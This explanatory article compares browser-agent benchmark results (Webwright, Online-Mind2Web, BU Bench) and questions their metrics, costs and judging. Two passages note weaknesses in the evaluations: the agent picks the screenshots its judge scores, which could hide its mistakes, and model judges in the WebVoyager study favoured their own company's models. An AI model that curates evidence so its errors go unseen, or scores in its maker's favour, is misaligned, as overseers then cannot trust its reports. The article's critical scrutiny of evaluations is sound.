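A change of harness can matter as much as a new model. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a terminal instead of a mouse. The agent writes programs that open browsers, fill in forms and save screenshots, and it must pass its own check before reporting that it has finished. On Odysseys, with a limit of 100 steps, this setup scored 60.1%, compared with 33.5% for GPT-5.4 in Jang and colleagues' harness.

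The 33.5% is a perfect rate, but Lu and colleagues don't name the metric behind the 60.1%. It can't be a perfect rate from a single run on all 200 tasks, because 60.1% of 200 is 120.2, which isn't a whole number of tasks. If it is a partial score, it should be compared with GPT-5.4's 55.4%, and the gain shrinks from 27 points to 5. The agent can also run a whole program in one step, so it can do far more in 100 steps than an agent that clicks.

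On Online-Mind2Web, Webwright scored 86.7% with GPT-5.4 and 84.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, according to the benchmark's model judge. The step limit mattered less than on Odysseys, since Webwright reached about 82% in the first 50 steps and gained 3 or 4 points in the next 50. Lu and colleagues told the agent to save screenshots at critical points so that the judge could score the session. Because the agent helped choose the evidence, its mistakes might be harder to spot.

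The top scores on this benchmark are now so high that they hardly separate the leading agents. Steel.dev lists 97.0% for a commercial agent from Browser Use, and Yutori reports 97.3% for Navigator n1.5, a difference of one task out of 300. Browser Use says it kept all 300 tasks, while many companies remove those they consider impossible. It blames its few failures on unavailable sites, ambiguous requests and websites that have changed, which, if right, would mean that most of the remaining errors are faults in the test.

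Independent testing has also slowed. Researchers at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have stopped adding new models to its *Online Mind2Web* page while they work on measuring reliability. In October 2026, they warned that the page overstates costs because their software counted some model responses twice.

*Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) describes version 2.1 of Browser Use's own, harder test, which has 180 long tasks on live websites. A judge scores each task from 0 to 100 with a weighted rubric, and the benchmark reports the average, so its results include partial credit. GPT-6.1 Sol leads the company's current leaderboard with 81.3, at $1.92 per task for the model alone. In Yue's October figures, the company's own agent scored 72.9 at about $0.11 per task. For someone running thousands of searches, the cheaper agent could easily be the better choice.

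Browser Use's earlier *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reported 80% for Claude Fable 5, at about $5.80 per task. That score is from the first version of the benchmark, which had a different set of 100 tasks, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 is nearly as good as GPT-6.1 Sol.

The judge for version 2.1 is GPT-5.6 Luna, and the two highest-scoring models also come from OpenAI. The judges in the WebVoyager study favored their own models, so scoring the same sessions with another company's judge would show whether the order on Browser Use's leaderboard depends on the judge.
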